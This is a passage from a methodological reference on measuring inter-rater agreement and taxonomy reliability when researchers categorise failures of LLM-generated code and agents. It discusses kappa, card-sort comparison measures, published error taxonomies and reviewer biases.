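interval = κ ± 1.96 × standard error

With 100 cards, √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) is 0.03. For the common error, dividing this by 0.50 gives a standard error of 0.06 and an interval from 0.68 to 0.92. For the rare error, dividing it by 0.18 gives a standard error of 0.17 and an interval from 0.12 to 0.77, which a more exact formula narrows slightly to between 0.16 and 0.73. The labels for the rare error could therefore be almost useless or fairly good. To estimate kappa to within 0.1, the team would need about 140 cards for the common error and more than 800 for the rare one.

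Few teams have 800 cards with two labels each, and many have a second reviewer read only part of the sample. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026) studied instruction files for AI coding agents from 150 software projects. Their protocol requires both coders to read at least 20% of the material, or 30 projects, and sets 0.60 as the lowest acceptable kappa. If a category applies to half of those 30 projects and kappa is exactly 0.60, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.89, so a category could pass or fail largely by luck.

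The formula also assumes independent cards. If many come from the same task, resampling whole tasks gives a safer interval for kappa too.

### What kappa means before and after there is a codebook

Cohen's kappa requires both reviewers to choose from the same list of labels. The open phase has no such list, so someone has to decide which differently worded labels mean the same thing before kappa can be calculated.

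Tambon and colleagues reported only percent agreement because they had no labels defined in advance and no fixed number of labels per program, which in their view made an agreement coefficient impossible to compute. This is true of their pilot, but from the first full round onwards the coders had a codebook with at least eight categories. The team could have treated each category as a separate yes-or-no question, as in the table of common and rare errors, and calculated a kappa for each, even for programs with multiple labels. Since the team published the coders' original labels, somebody could still do the calculation.

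Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, calculated kappa after an open phase. They asked three models to repair bugs in Java programs and to answer questions about the bugs, such as which lines of code run during a test. Two authors separately wrote descriptive codes for 812 sampled outputs. The team merged similar codes into a preliminary codebook and used it to compare the two authors' labels. It is good that the labels date from before the discussion of conflicts, but the codebook came from the same codes it was used to compare, and merging can turn two different codes into a match. The resulting kappa measures how similar the two readings were after merging, and is weaker evidence of whether the codebook would work on new outputs.

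Once a codebook is fixed, kappa measures how consistently two people who follow the written definitions put the same cards in the same categories. It doesn't measure whether the categories are useful. Suppose a codebook divides wrong programs into those with an odd number of lines and those with an even number. Two careful reviewers would reach a kappa of 1.0, but the categories wouldn't explain why the programs fail. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) distinguishes reliability, which means getting the same answer each time, from validity, which means getting the correct answer.

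A team that looks only at kappa may therefore come to favour categories that are easy to recognise. Reviewers will nearly always agree more on "crash" than on "misread the task", because they can see a crash on the screen but have to infer a misreading from the code.

### The same reviewers can produce different figures

Discussion affects the coefficient most, since any coefficient equals 1 once reviewers have settled every conflict. McDonald and colleagues call what reviewers reach through discussion "agreement" and reserve "reliability" for people independently giving the same label. *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a lesson from Virginia Tech, explains that a team that builds its codebook by consensus can't calculate a coefficient from the cards it has discussed, so it should set aside fresh cards and have both people label them alone.

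Published descriptions often leave it unclear what coders discussed before scoring. *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (2021), a review of how researchers report agreement, quotes a study whose two coders worked independently but "met frequently to discuss codes in order to ensure high inter-rater reliability". It is unclear from this description whether they discussed definitions between batches, in which case the agreement figure may be sound, or the cards they were about to score, in which case it isn't.

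The choice of cards used to calculate kappa matters almost as much. In *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code*, two labellers sorted 196 programs together and another 296 separately. Kappa was 0.846 for the five broad categories and 0.735 for the subcategories. The labellers calculated it "once all samples were labeled". It's unclear whether they included the 196 programs sorted together, but they most likely didn't. If they did, those programs would count as perfect agreement, and all the disagreement would come from the other 296. Assuming the same chance agreement, the gap between kappa and 1 for those 296 alone would be 492/296, or 1.66, times as large. Kappa would then be about 0.74 for the broad categories and 0.56 for the subcategories.

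The same worry is minor for *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*. The team practised on 50 reports before labelling all 705, and kappa exceeded 0.92 for symptoms, causes and the stage where the problem arose. Even if the 50 practice reports were among the 705 and produced no disagreements, an overall kappa of 0.92 would still put kappa for the other 655 at about 0.91.

Díaz and colleagues have a stricter procedure for choosing cards. If a category falls short of 0.60, they revise the codebook, freeze the new version and apply it to a different block of material, so that reviewers can't pass by remembering how they settled the earlier cases. They drop any category that fails again after a correction. This protects readers from unreliable percentages, but it could also remove an important but subtle kind of failure, so it would be wise to list the dropped categories. If a disagreement turns out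 to be a one-time slip, such as a copying error, the coders may instead correct it and recalculate. This is reasonable for obvious slips, but it can only raise kappa, because nobody looks for slips among the cards on which the coders agreed.

*Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* reports agreement of 0.846 for broad categories and 0.735 for subcategories. The gap is unsurprising, since broad categories hide disagreements just as merging categories does. A paper that draws conclusions about subcategories therefore needs to report agreement on subcategories. An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on some categories when high agreement on another raises it. In the earlier example with 100 cards and three causes, the reviewers' overall kappa was 0.62. When each cause is treated as a separate yes-or-no question, kappa is 0.87 for "faulty logic", 0.52 for "misread the task" and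 0.50 for "missed a special case".

Some judgements are also harder than others, even for the same reviewers. Cai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for what was wrong with the models' repairs and 0.49 for what was wrong with their understanding of the bugs. A reviewer who judges a repair can look at the compiler's messages, the failing tests and the fix that a human developer wrote. To explain why a model wrongly predicted which lines would run, the reviewer has to choose the code structure mainly responsible, and one passage may contain both a loop and a branch. That probably explains much of the gap. Averaging the two figures would have hidden the lower agreement on the models' understanding.

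Liu and colleagues report agreement values between 0.72 and 0.77 for pairs of annotators, based on the labels they assigned separately before discussing conflicts. Four annotators make six possible pairs, so if the pairs shared the 150 issues evenly, each pair had only about 25 in common. The range of 0.72 to 0.77 shows only how the published estimates differ, and a confidence interval would be wider.

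| Study | What the reviewers judged | Kappa | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Errors in repairs | 0.82 | Codebook built from the same cards |
| Cai and colleagues | Errors in understanding | 0.49 | Codebook built from the same cards |
| *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* | Broad category | 0.846 | Categories developed jointly on 196 programs |
| *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* | Subcategory | 0.735 | Categories developed jointly on 196 programs |
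| Liu and colleagues | Failure type and decisive step | 0.72 to 0.77 | Shared codebook, still open to changes |
| *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* | Symptom, cause and stage | Above 0.92 | Practice on 50 reports |

These values are a poor basis for ranking the studies because the labeling tasks differ in difficulty. Labeling a report of a program running out of memory is much easier than labeling an agent's decisive error in a run of fifty steps, so a kappa of 0.75 on the harder task may reflect better work than 0.92 on the easier one.

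### Where "almost perfect" comes from

Authors often describe kappa values in words. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* calls its values above 0.92 "almost perfect agreement" and treats them as confirmation that the analysis is "robust and reproducible". The phrase goes back to Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which labels values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect.

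Landis and Koch gave no derivation for these limits. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans reviewed the records of 218 patients and sorted them into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The published counts give a kappa of 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for those from New Orleans. Before rounding, the first value is 0.208, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair". McDonald and colleagues found that other works had cited the scale roughly 46,000 times by 2019.

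*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, advises against such labels for three reasons. First, the acceptable level of agreement depends on the use. An agreement of 0.70 may be enough for a heart-rate monitor worn by recreational runners but not for one in a hospital. Second, researchers also apply the scale to coefficients it was never meant for. Third, the labels usually don't take the confidence interval into account.

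All three problems affect failure studies. On the Landis and Koch scale, the 90% agreement on the rare error is "moderate" when measured by kappa (0.44) but would be "almost perfect" when measured by AC1 (0.88). The 2021 review of grounded theory studies found a paper that applied the scale to raw agreement and called 75% "substantial". With two equally common categories, 75% agreement is a kappa of 0.50, which is only "moderate".

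Gwet proposed keeping the labels but accounting for uncertainty when assigning them. As *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* explains, the analyst assigns a level only if the data support it with 95% confidence. For example, a kappa of 0.85 from 100 cards, with two equally common categories, has a standard error of about 0.05, so there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the true value is 0.80 or lower. Under Gwet's rule this result is "substantial", although nearly every paper would call it "almost perfect".

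Authors use different thresholds for agreement. Al-Kaswan and colleagues call agreement "almost perfect" from 0.90, while Liu and colleagues compare their values with a "conventional" threshold of 0.6. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, quoted by McDonald and colleagues, asks for an alpha of at least 0.800 and accepts 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. The 0.49 reported by Cai and colleagues is too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's standard, but counts as "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

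A threshold makes more sense if it is based on how people will use the labels. Someone who only wants to collect examples of a failure can accept a category on which reviewers often differ, since a person will read the examples anyway. Someone who plans to choose between two models based on "misread the task" rates of 30% and 25% needs much better agreement. McDonald and colleagues suggest that authors state and justify a threshold before the analysis, which at least prevents them from picking one because their result passes it.

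### Whether to measure agreement at all

Some researchers think that agreement coefficients shouldn't be used in this kind of work. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, whose six steps of thematic analysis many software engineers follow, call their own approach reflexive. In their view, researchers create themes rather than find them in the data, and they do so using knowledge and experience that another person may not share. Two coders may choose the same label only because they had the same training, and a coder who sees something others miss isn't making an error. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes the position similarly and lists reflection on the researcher's own influence, a documented trail of decisions, and depth of analysis as replacements for the coefficient.

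In part of a failure study, a category that only one sorter finds can still be valuable. Suppose one of two sorters has written compilers for years and notices that a dozen apparently unrelated errors all come from the same misunderstanding of how Python handles default values. The other sorter doesn't see it. Their agreement on these cards would be close to zero, but this might be the most valuable observation in the project. The team would lose it if they kept only the categories that both people had found alone. McDonald and colleagues likewise warn that pursuing reliability can make researchers less sensitive to complex ideas.

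Many researchers settle disagreements by discussing them, as several of the teams described earlier did. For difficult cards, this has an advantage over a vote or an average because the final label takes into account everything the reviewers noticed. The discussion can also produce written reasons, which are more useful to a later reader than a number.

In human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, researchers negotiate agreement more often than they measure it. McDonald and colleagues examined papers from two of the field's leading conferences between 2016 and 2018. Of the 251 papers that described their qualitative analysis, 139 mentioned some way of reaching agreement, but only 32 (12.7% of the 251) reported a measure of it. Six of those 32 gave a plain percentage without naming a method. Scores were more common in papers that mentioned a codebook, appearing in 10 of 27. *Reliability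 in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) also observes that few software engineering studies test how reliable their coding is.

McDonald and colleagues don't regard this as a failing in itself. They see little point in an agreement score when the codes are only a step towards a theory, when a single expert does the analysis, or when the coding takes hardly any interpretation. They followed this advice in their own study. They measured agreement on which papers counted as qualitative, because two people would then divide the remaining papers between them, and got a kappa of 0.849 on 70 papers. They didn't measure agreement on whether a paper mentioned a particular statistic.

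One of their rules of thumb, that a yes-or-no code probably needs only one coder, doesn't carry over well to model failures. The need for a second coder depends on how much the coders have to interpret. The rule works for questions like "Does the paper report a kappa?", but experts could disagree about "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake?", which is also a yes-or-no question.

The best reason to measure agreement in a failure study is that these studies report how often each failure occurs. Cai and colleagues report that 46 of 185 faulty tests written by the models, or 24.9%, left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. Two reviewers labelled the tests, and their first labels for this kind of judgement had a kappa of 0.49. Two more senior authors joined the discussions that settled the conflicts, which may well have improved the labels. But a reader can't tell from the percentage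 how much it would have changed if other people had decided the labels. McDonald and colleagues agree that there is a "strong argument" for measuring reliability when findings depend on frequency counts, and they say a score may also help when authors claim that one topic is more common than another.

Braun and Clarke's objection therefore has most force while a team is inventing categories, and much less once the team reports how common each one is. A study that only describes how a model fails, with good examples of each failure, can omit kappa, but a study that ranks failures by frequency can't use freedom of interpretation to justify leaving it out. Most teams can both measure agreement and negotiate labels, because they already label separately before they talk. They only need to save their first labels and calculate kappa before the meeting.

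Dropping the coefficient doesn't guarantee more thoughtful work either. *Performing Rigor* (2026), which analyses 919 publications that cite the article by McDonald and colleagues, warns that statements about the researchers' position can also become a routine performed for reviewers.

Two reviewers can have a good kappa and still report different frequencies for a category, which matters in a study that ranks categories. In the rare-error example, if A alone had answered yes on all ten disputed cards, both reviewers would still have answered yes for five cards and no for 85. Percent agreement would stay at 90%, and kappa would rise slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. But A would report that the error occurs in 15% of the failures, and B that it occurs in 5%. In the original example, both would have reported 10%, because their disagreements cancelled out.

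Landis and Koch treated whether reviewers use each category equally often as a separate question with its own statistical test. In their example, two neurologists diagnosed the same 149 Winnipeg patients. The one from Winnipeg rated multiple sclerosis as certain in 56% of them, and the one from New Orleans in 30%. Failure studies have adopted the paper's verbal scale much more readily than its comparison of totals, which would often be more useful. The comparison requires only two extra columns in the results table, showing each reviewer's percentages from before the discussion. If "misread the task" is the largest category in both columns, its top rank doesn't depend on which of the two reviewers did the labelling.

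## Whether another team would build the same taxonomy

Two people can apply a codebook almost identically, and so reach a high kappa, even if a second team starting from the same unsorted cards would have created different categories.

*Novices Perform Like Experts on a Closed Card Sort* reports that novices' piles tended to match experts' in a closed sort, where the researchers supplied the categories, but that novices did not perform like experts in an open sort, where people had to make up their own.

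Something similar can happen within one team. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail When Generating Code?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied 557 wrong programs from six models. They labelled each program by what was wrong with it (its "semantic" characteristics) and where in the code the error was (its "syntactic" characteristics). Two authors read 160 programs and drew up a codebook with seven semantic and eight syntactic types. Two more authors joined them, and all four labelled ten new programs. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.37 for the semantic types and 0.32 for the syntactic ones, and the team concluded that the codebook lacked some types of error. After revisions and another ten programs, kappa was close to 0.7 for both. A third batch of ten produced nothing new. The final codebook had 13 semantic and 14 syntactic types, and two of the authors reached a kappa of 0.91 on both when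 they labelled the remaining programs with it.

The team added twelve types, nearly doubling the codebook. Most of them were probably present in the first 160 programs, where the original pair had given them a different or broader label. The 20 new programs can hardly explain the growth, because a type that never occurred in the first 160 probably makes up less than 2% of failures and would appear in 20 more programs at most a third of the time. Without the newcomers, the pair might still have reached a high kappa with their shorter codebook. The newcomers had already seen that codebook, so a team starting without it could have differed more.

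### How alike two sorts are

Suppose team A sorts six cards into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and team B sorts them into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The teams have no common list of categories, so kappa doesn't apply. But we can check, for each of the 15 pairs of cards, whether each team put the two cards in the same pile.

| | Together in B | Apart in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Together in A** | 2 | 4 |
| **Apart in A** | 1 | 8 |

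The Rand index is the share of pairs that both teams treated the same way, here (2 + 8) / 15, or 0.67. This is weak evidence of agreement, because most of it comes from pairs that both teams kept apart, which often happens by chance when there are many piles. If two people sorted 100 cards at random into ten piles of ten, their Rand index would average about 0.83.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. It looks only at pairs that are together in both sorts and subtracts the number expected by chance:

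adjusted Rand index = (together in both − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Of the 15 possible pairs, team A put 6 together and team B put 3, so we would expect them to share 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 pairs by chance. The maximum is the average of the two totals, 4.5. The teams shared 2 pairs, so the score is (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or 0.24. Identical sorts score 1, and random ones score about 0.

The two sorts of the seven wrong answers at the start of this reference score −0.08. Sorting by cause groups four pairs of answers together, and sorting by visible effect groups seven, but only one pair is together in both sorts, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Both sorts were sensible, so a low score doesn't mean either team did poor work.

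Edit distance, which counts the cards that have to move, is easier to interpret. Teams A and B are two moves apart, because cards 3 and 4 need a pile of their own. The teams can then discuss those two cards. However, edit distance is not corrected for chance, and it tends to increase with the number of cards.

Neither measure clearly distinguishes a difference in detail from a conflict. Suppose team C sorts the cards into {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} and {6}. This sort is also two moves from team A's, and its adjusted Rand index with A's is 0.38, only a little higher than B's. But C has subdivided A's piles, while B has grouped two cards that A separated. One can tell these cases apart by checking what share of the pairs grouped together in the finer sort are also together in the coarser sort. The share is 100% for C and 67% for B.

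With more than two sorters, the usual starting point is a matrix of how often each pair of cards shares a pile. If a fourth sorter chooses {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5, 6}, the matrix for A, B and this sorter is:

| Card | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | | | | 2 | 2 |
| **5** | | | | | 3 |

Cluster analysis joins the closest cards first. Here it joins cards 1 and 2, and cards 5 and 6, then adds card 4 to {5, 6}. Card 3 joins {1, 2} last, and its place there is doubtful because the matrix shows that only one of the three sorters put it there. An analyst who wants two categories gets {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and one who wants three gets {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5, 6}.

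### What happens when website designers repeat a sort

*Cross-study Reliability of the Open Card Sorting Method* describes six open sorts by 140 technology students and practitioners. Three groups sorted the same 38 cards for a travel website, and three others sorted the same 55 cards for an online shop. Each group had 16 to 34 members.

The researchers made a matrix for each group and compared the matrices for the same website. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. Each card appears in many pairs, so the cells of a matrix aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test would be misleading. They instead used the Mantel test, which shuffles the cards in one matrix thousands of times to see how often chance produces a correlation at least as strong. All the correlations were significant, but this shows only that the groups' sorts were related. Rank correlations for the same matrices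 were lower, between 0.42 and 0.85.

Agreement was highest for the cards people considered most alike. The lowest-level clusters were 91% to 97% similar across groups. Turning a cluster tree into a set of menus, though, requires deciding where to cut it. The researchers used a statistical rule to cut each tree at the point where adding more clusters stopped explaining much more of the variation. The resulting menus agreed on 63% to 93% of the cards. In the worst case, 14 of the 38 travel cards ended up in different places, even though the groups had similar backgrounds and the same rule determined the cut. The comparison did not include the names people gave their piles.

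Having the same people sort the cards a second time shows how much of the variation comes from individuals changing their minds. Pampoukidou and Katsanos (2021) examined this in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Open Card Sorting Method*. Without such a baseline, researchers can easily attribute a difference between two teams to expertise when either team's own sort might have changed almost as much after a month.

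Agreement also depends on the subject of the cards. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?*, had 160 people in the United Kingdom sort either household electrical goods or banking services. Half sorted all 50 cards in their set, and the others sorted a random 30. The matrices from the full and reduced sets correlated at 0.93 for household goods and 0.78 for banking. When the researchers turned the matrices into clusters and compared these with adjusted mutual information, another chance-corrected measure, the scores were 0.71 for household goods and 0.49 for banking.

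Even among people who sorted the full set, banking produced less consistent results. The matrices from two randomly chosen groups of about 13 people correlated at 0.91 on average for household goods but only 0.68 for banking. Category names also varied more. Of the 304 categories people created for banking, 52 had no thematic match in anyone else's sort, compared with 10 of 239 for household goods. This may be because most people know what household goods are for but have to guess what some financial products do.

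### From menu labels to failed programs

The closest of these studies to failure analysis is Alam and Mueller's *Assessing Clustering Methods to Establish Reliability and Consensus in Card Sorting Tasks* (2021). They study how to categorize statements about a system or tool when no theory supplies a coding scheme. Several raters sort the statements independently, and the researchers use clustering to combine the sorts into a common taxonomy. They tried this on interviews with physicians and on data from a website design study. Different clustering methods gave very similar high-level results, and the groupings were consistent enough to suggest that the raters agreed with one another.

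This supports using independent sorts for longer and messier material than menu labels. Two teams sorting failures also seem likely to agree on many of the closest pairs and some broad divisions, and to disagree more about where one category ends and the next begins. The banking results suggest that they will agree less if they don't fully understand the cards.

The correlation values don't carry over to failure taxonomies, because they compare averages over many people. Those averages are much more stable than individual sorts, and a failure taxonomy usually comes from one joint sort by a few researchers. Kuric and colleagues needed 14 people before resampled matrices for the full banking set correlated at 0.90, and 35 before the clusters reached 0.80 on adjusted mutual information. In *Sample Size Requirements for Stable Clustering of Free Partition Sorting Data*, Harloff, Stringer and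 Perry (2013) studied six collections of sorts, on subjects from kinship terms to prenatal tests. They found that how quickly clusters settle depends on the subject, the clustering method and the number of clusters, so the number of sorters needed varies between studies.

People who sort website cards also have a common purpose, because they all imagine looking for something on the site. Researchers who sort failures may have different purposes, such as finding causes, symptoms or remedies. They may also disagree about what went wrong in a failed program, before they even decide where it belongs. To separate these problems, a team could have one group sort the original outputs and another sort short descriptions of the same failures. If people agree much more when they sort the descriptions, most of the disagreement over the original outputs is about what went wrong.

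Dividing the cards among many sorters saves less work than expected, because only some of them see any given pair. In the study by Kuric and colleagues, each person in the divided groups saw 30 of 50 cards, so about 35% of them saw any given pair. If each sorter gets 60 of 300 failures, only about 4% see a given pair, and 25 sorters provide an average of one judgement per pair. Having everyone sort the same 50 failures is better.

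### Three published lists of coding errors

Several teams have published taxonomies of wrong code after asking nearly the same question, so comparing their results is a rough test of whether different teams build the same taxonomy. Tambon and colleagues found ten patterns in 333 programs. Wang and colleagues arrived at their two-part scheme. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, found 17 types in seven categories. The models studied are old, so the lists are useful here only as records of how people sort.

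The table matches categories by their definitions and examples, using the semantic types from Wang and colleagues. "API misuse" means calling the wrong library function or the right one incorrectly. The percentages are shares of all labels.

| Tambon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation (21%) | Wrong direction, missing steps | Partial or completely incorrect implementation (19%) |
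| Missing corner case (15%) | Missing condition | Missing condition (14%) |
| Wrong attribute, wrong input type (14%) | Wrong method or variable | API misuse (11%) |
| Hallucinated object (10%) | Undefined name | No clear match |
| Incomplete generation (10%) | Only comments, meaningless code | No clear match |
| Silly mistake (10%) | No clear match | No clear match |
| Non-prompted consideration (8%) | No clear match | Partly output format mismatch (9%) |
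| Prompt-biased code (7%) | No clear match | Listed as a cause |
| Syntax error (6%) | No clear match | Excluded |
| No clear match | Incorrect condition | Conditional misalignment (16%) |
| No clear match | Incorrect arithmetic | Partly incorrect math knowledge (14%) |
| No clear match | No clear match | Index, text-pattern and bit-mask errors (9%) |

Only the first three rows have a reasonably close match in all three lists. All three teams noticed models misunderstanding the task, overlooking special cases and misusing existing code. These categories cover about half of the labels in the study by Tambon and colleagues. Readers can have more confidence in them than in "silly mistake", which covers things like an if-statement that does the same thing in both branches.

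However, teams with similar category names may still sort the same failures differently. Wang and colleagues' example of an "incorrect condition" is a program that converts numbers to another base but returns an empty string for zero, although they also have a category called "missing condition". Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, the program belongs in "missing condition", because it has no check for zero. Tambon and colleagues would most likely call it a missing corner case. The table puts "incorrect condition" and "missing condition" on separate rows, so the program's row depends on which team sorts it. If this is true of many programs, the table makes the taxonomies look more alike than they are.

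The mapping can also make the taxonomies look less alike. Chen and colleagues say that earlier studies overlooked ten of their 17 types. One is the "minor output format mismatch", where only the form of the program's result is wrong. But Wang and colleagues have a syntactic type called "incorrect return value", which covers values in an unexpected format. Tambon and colleagues describe a model that converts its result to a whole number without being asked, and call it a non-prompted consideration. Both teams had noticed similar errors but put them in different categories. Some of the ten types may still be new, since Chen and colleagues used many more tasks and included Java as well as Python. The number of new types depends heavily on how similar two types must be to count as a match.

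Other differences come from whether teams classify failures by symptom or by cause. For Tambon and colleagues, code that works only for the example in the prompt is a type of bug. Chen and colleagues list six reasons for mistakes separately from the types of mistake, and poor examples in the prompt are one of those reasons. Edge cases are another, even though the mistake type "missing condition" already covers them. *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, an earlier study that also used open card sorting, has four groups: compilation and runtime errors, wrong output, poor style, and inefficiency. Tambon and colleagues compare their results with it and match at least two of their patterns, misinterpretations and missing corner cases, to the single symptom "wrong output".

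This choice can change a study's conclusions about models. Wang and colleagues found that the six models had similar distributions of error locations but quite different distributions of semantic errors. Using the same 557 programs, a team that recorded only locations would have concluded that the models fail in much the same way, while a team that recorded only what was wrong would have concluded that they fail differently.

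The teams' results also point to different main weaknesses. The largest pattern Tambon and colleagues found was misinterpretation. For Chen and colleagues it was condition errors, whose two types together made up 30% of mistakes. Wang and colleagues name incorrect conditions and code that goes in the wrong direction as the most common errors. These differences may partly reflect where the teams looked. When Chen and colleagues compared wrong programs with corrected versions, they concentrated on control statements such as "if" and "while", which would make faulty conditions easier to notice.

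But not all of this is due to the sorters, because the failures differed as well. Tambon and colleagues used functions from real software projects, while the other two teams used short, self-contained exercises. Chen and colleagues removed programs that didn't compile, so they couldn't have found syntax errors. The failures also depend on the model. In the study by Tambon and colleagues, the same people used the same codebook to sort failures from CodeGen and Codex, two of the three models, but missing corner cases made up 6% of the labels for CodeGen and 24% for Codex. In the study by Wang and colleagues, four weaker models supplied 497 of the 557 programs. GPT-4 supplied only 18, which contained nine of the 13 semantic types.

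Chen and colleagues mention two studies that come closer to a fair comparison. Tambon and colleagues and a team led by Zhang both categorised wrong Python code written for the CoderEval tasks. One list has ten types and the other has eight. The similar length is weak evidence of agreement, since two lists of equal length can divide the programs in completely different ways. Measuring agreement would require both teams' labels for the same programs.

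### Giving the same failures to two teams

A research group could test this directly with model failures it has collected. It would give perhaps 60 failures from different tasks to two pairs of people who don't talk to each other. Both pairs should get the same statement of purpose, such as "find errors that clearer instructions could prevent", because otherwise they may differ only because one sorted by cause and the other by symptom. They should get no categories or example labels. Each pair then sorts the failures into piles and writes a codebook.

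The group can calculate the adjusted Rand index from the piles and look at which categories overlap. The pairs then exchange codebooks and label a fresh set of cards. If they agree well with a shared codebook but their original piles had a low index, both codebooks are usable and the choice between them was largely a matter of judgement. If they also agree poorly with a shared codebook, the definitions need work before anyone compares taxonomies. The index can also be used to compare taxonomies that a language model produces on different runs.

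A second sort of 60 short programs would take about 20 person-hours at the pace of Tambon and colleagues. No established score counts as good enough, but the group can have one pair sort the cards again a few weeks later, without access to their old piles. If the two pairs' sorts differ about as much as the one pair's first and second sorts, changing the team made little difference.

A second team can sometimes reuse published failures instead of collecting its own. Wang and colleagues published their wrong programs and labels, as did Tambon and colleagues, so another team could sort a sample of these programs without looking at the labels, then compare the results. The index requires each card to be in only one pile, so programs with several labels would first need a main label. The team could instead compare only the programs to which Tambon and colleagues gave a single label, but these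 are probably easier to sort and would make agreement look better than it is.

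## Biases that agreement between reviewers does not reveal

Agreement figures only reveal errors that reviewers don't share. Suppose two people sort 100 wrong answers and put the same 30 under "misread the task". In 12 of those 30, the task description was ambiguous and the model chose a sensible interpretation, but both reviewers had seen the reference answer and thought the intended meaning was obvious. Kappa counts those 12 answers as agreement. The category's published share is 30% when it should be 18%, and a third reviewer with the same reference answers would probably make the same mistake.

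Reviewers tend to make the same errors when they read the cards in the same order, learn from the same examples or report to the same senior colleague. Most useful checks change one of these conditions for one reviewer, or for some of the cards, so that the condition's effect shows up as disagreement.

### The first cards and the codebook's examples

The first examples reviewers see of a kind of failure can shape what they look for later. If the first special case they see is the crash on an empty list, they may think of special cases as unusually short inputs. Both reviewers might then put the answer that starts its running maximum at 0 under "faulty logic", although it fails only on lists of negative numbers.

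*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of first impressions by having 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Seeing three correct figures first, rather than three wrong ones, made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the next seven. However, they were forming an impression of the AI's reliability, not inventing categories, and every figure was either right or wrong. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the argument that anchoring occurs in an open sort.

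Shuffling the cards separately for each reviewer takes almost no effort. Each reviewer can still anchor on the early cards, but those cards now differ between reviewers, so the anchoring is more likely to cause disagreements that the team will notice. A team that meets after every batch can shuffle within batches.

There is better evidence that examples in written instructions influence what people write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 collections of test items that crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions with examples. On average, the most common word pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the items. In one set of questions about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. The paper also tested instructions without examples for two collections, and the dominant pattern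 was much rarer.

These workers wrote questions rather than labeling failures, so the percentages don't apply to labeling. But an example in a codebook could narrow a category in a similar way. If the only example of "misread the task" is the answer that ignores the word "distinct", reviewers may look for overlooked words and not think of the answer that prints its result.

Beesetty raises this concern about the study of mathematical word problems. Two rounds of native speakers agreed fairly well on whether a model had noticed a detail and then dropped it, but all had read the same example, in which a model works out a quantity and leaves it out of the last step. They may have agreed because the example led them all to the same narrow reading. Another round with a different example would test this. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing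 pool of examples, which would also work for a codebook.

### Categories from an earlier taxonomy

Starting from a published list of categories makes studies easier to compare, but it can also make reviewers agree on categories that don't suit the failures. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 1,196 AI agent failures from GitHub into a taxonomy of 65 types. They compared it with MAST, an earlier taxonomy of 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems, and found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Reviewers who had started with MAST and had no "none of these" option would have had to put most of these failures into unsuitable categories, and they could have done so quite consistently.

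It is also hard to judge whether an existing category covers a failure. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures one by one and decided that 39 could not be expressed in MAST, but their type-by-type comparison implied 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only about 0.32. The team that proposed the new taxonomy also made the comparison, and MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. So the 63% shows a difference in scope and doesn't make MAST the worse taxonomy.

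A team that wants to use an existing list can have one person sort about 50 cards before seeing the list. Any pile that doesn't fit the list needs a new category or a written reason for leaving it out.

### Knowing the right answer

Once reviewers know the right answer, a model's mistake can look more obvious than it was. One task in Tambon and colleagues' study asked for a function that checks whether a host (the name or address of a computer) is the local machine. Codex's program accepted three common ways of referring to the local machine. The reference solution also accepted the machine's own network name, so the team labelled the program "missing corner case". That label correctly describes how the program differs from the reference, but the task description doesn't mention the network name, and a reviewer without the reference solution might have found nothing wrong.

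Another task had a stray line break that made its description ambiguous. Up to 72% of the bug labels for this task were "missing corner case", and the team worked out the intended meaning by checking the reference solution. However, an unclear description doesn't always account for a model's failure. For a third task, the team found that the description didn't match what the tests required, yet every model solved it at least once.

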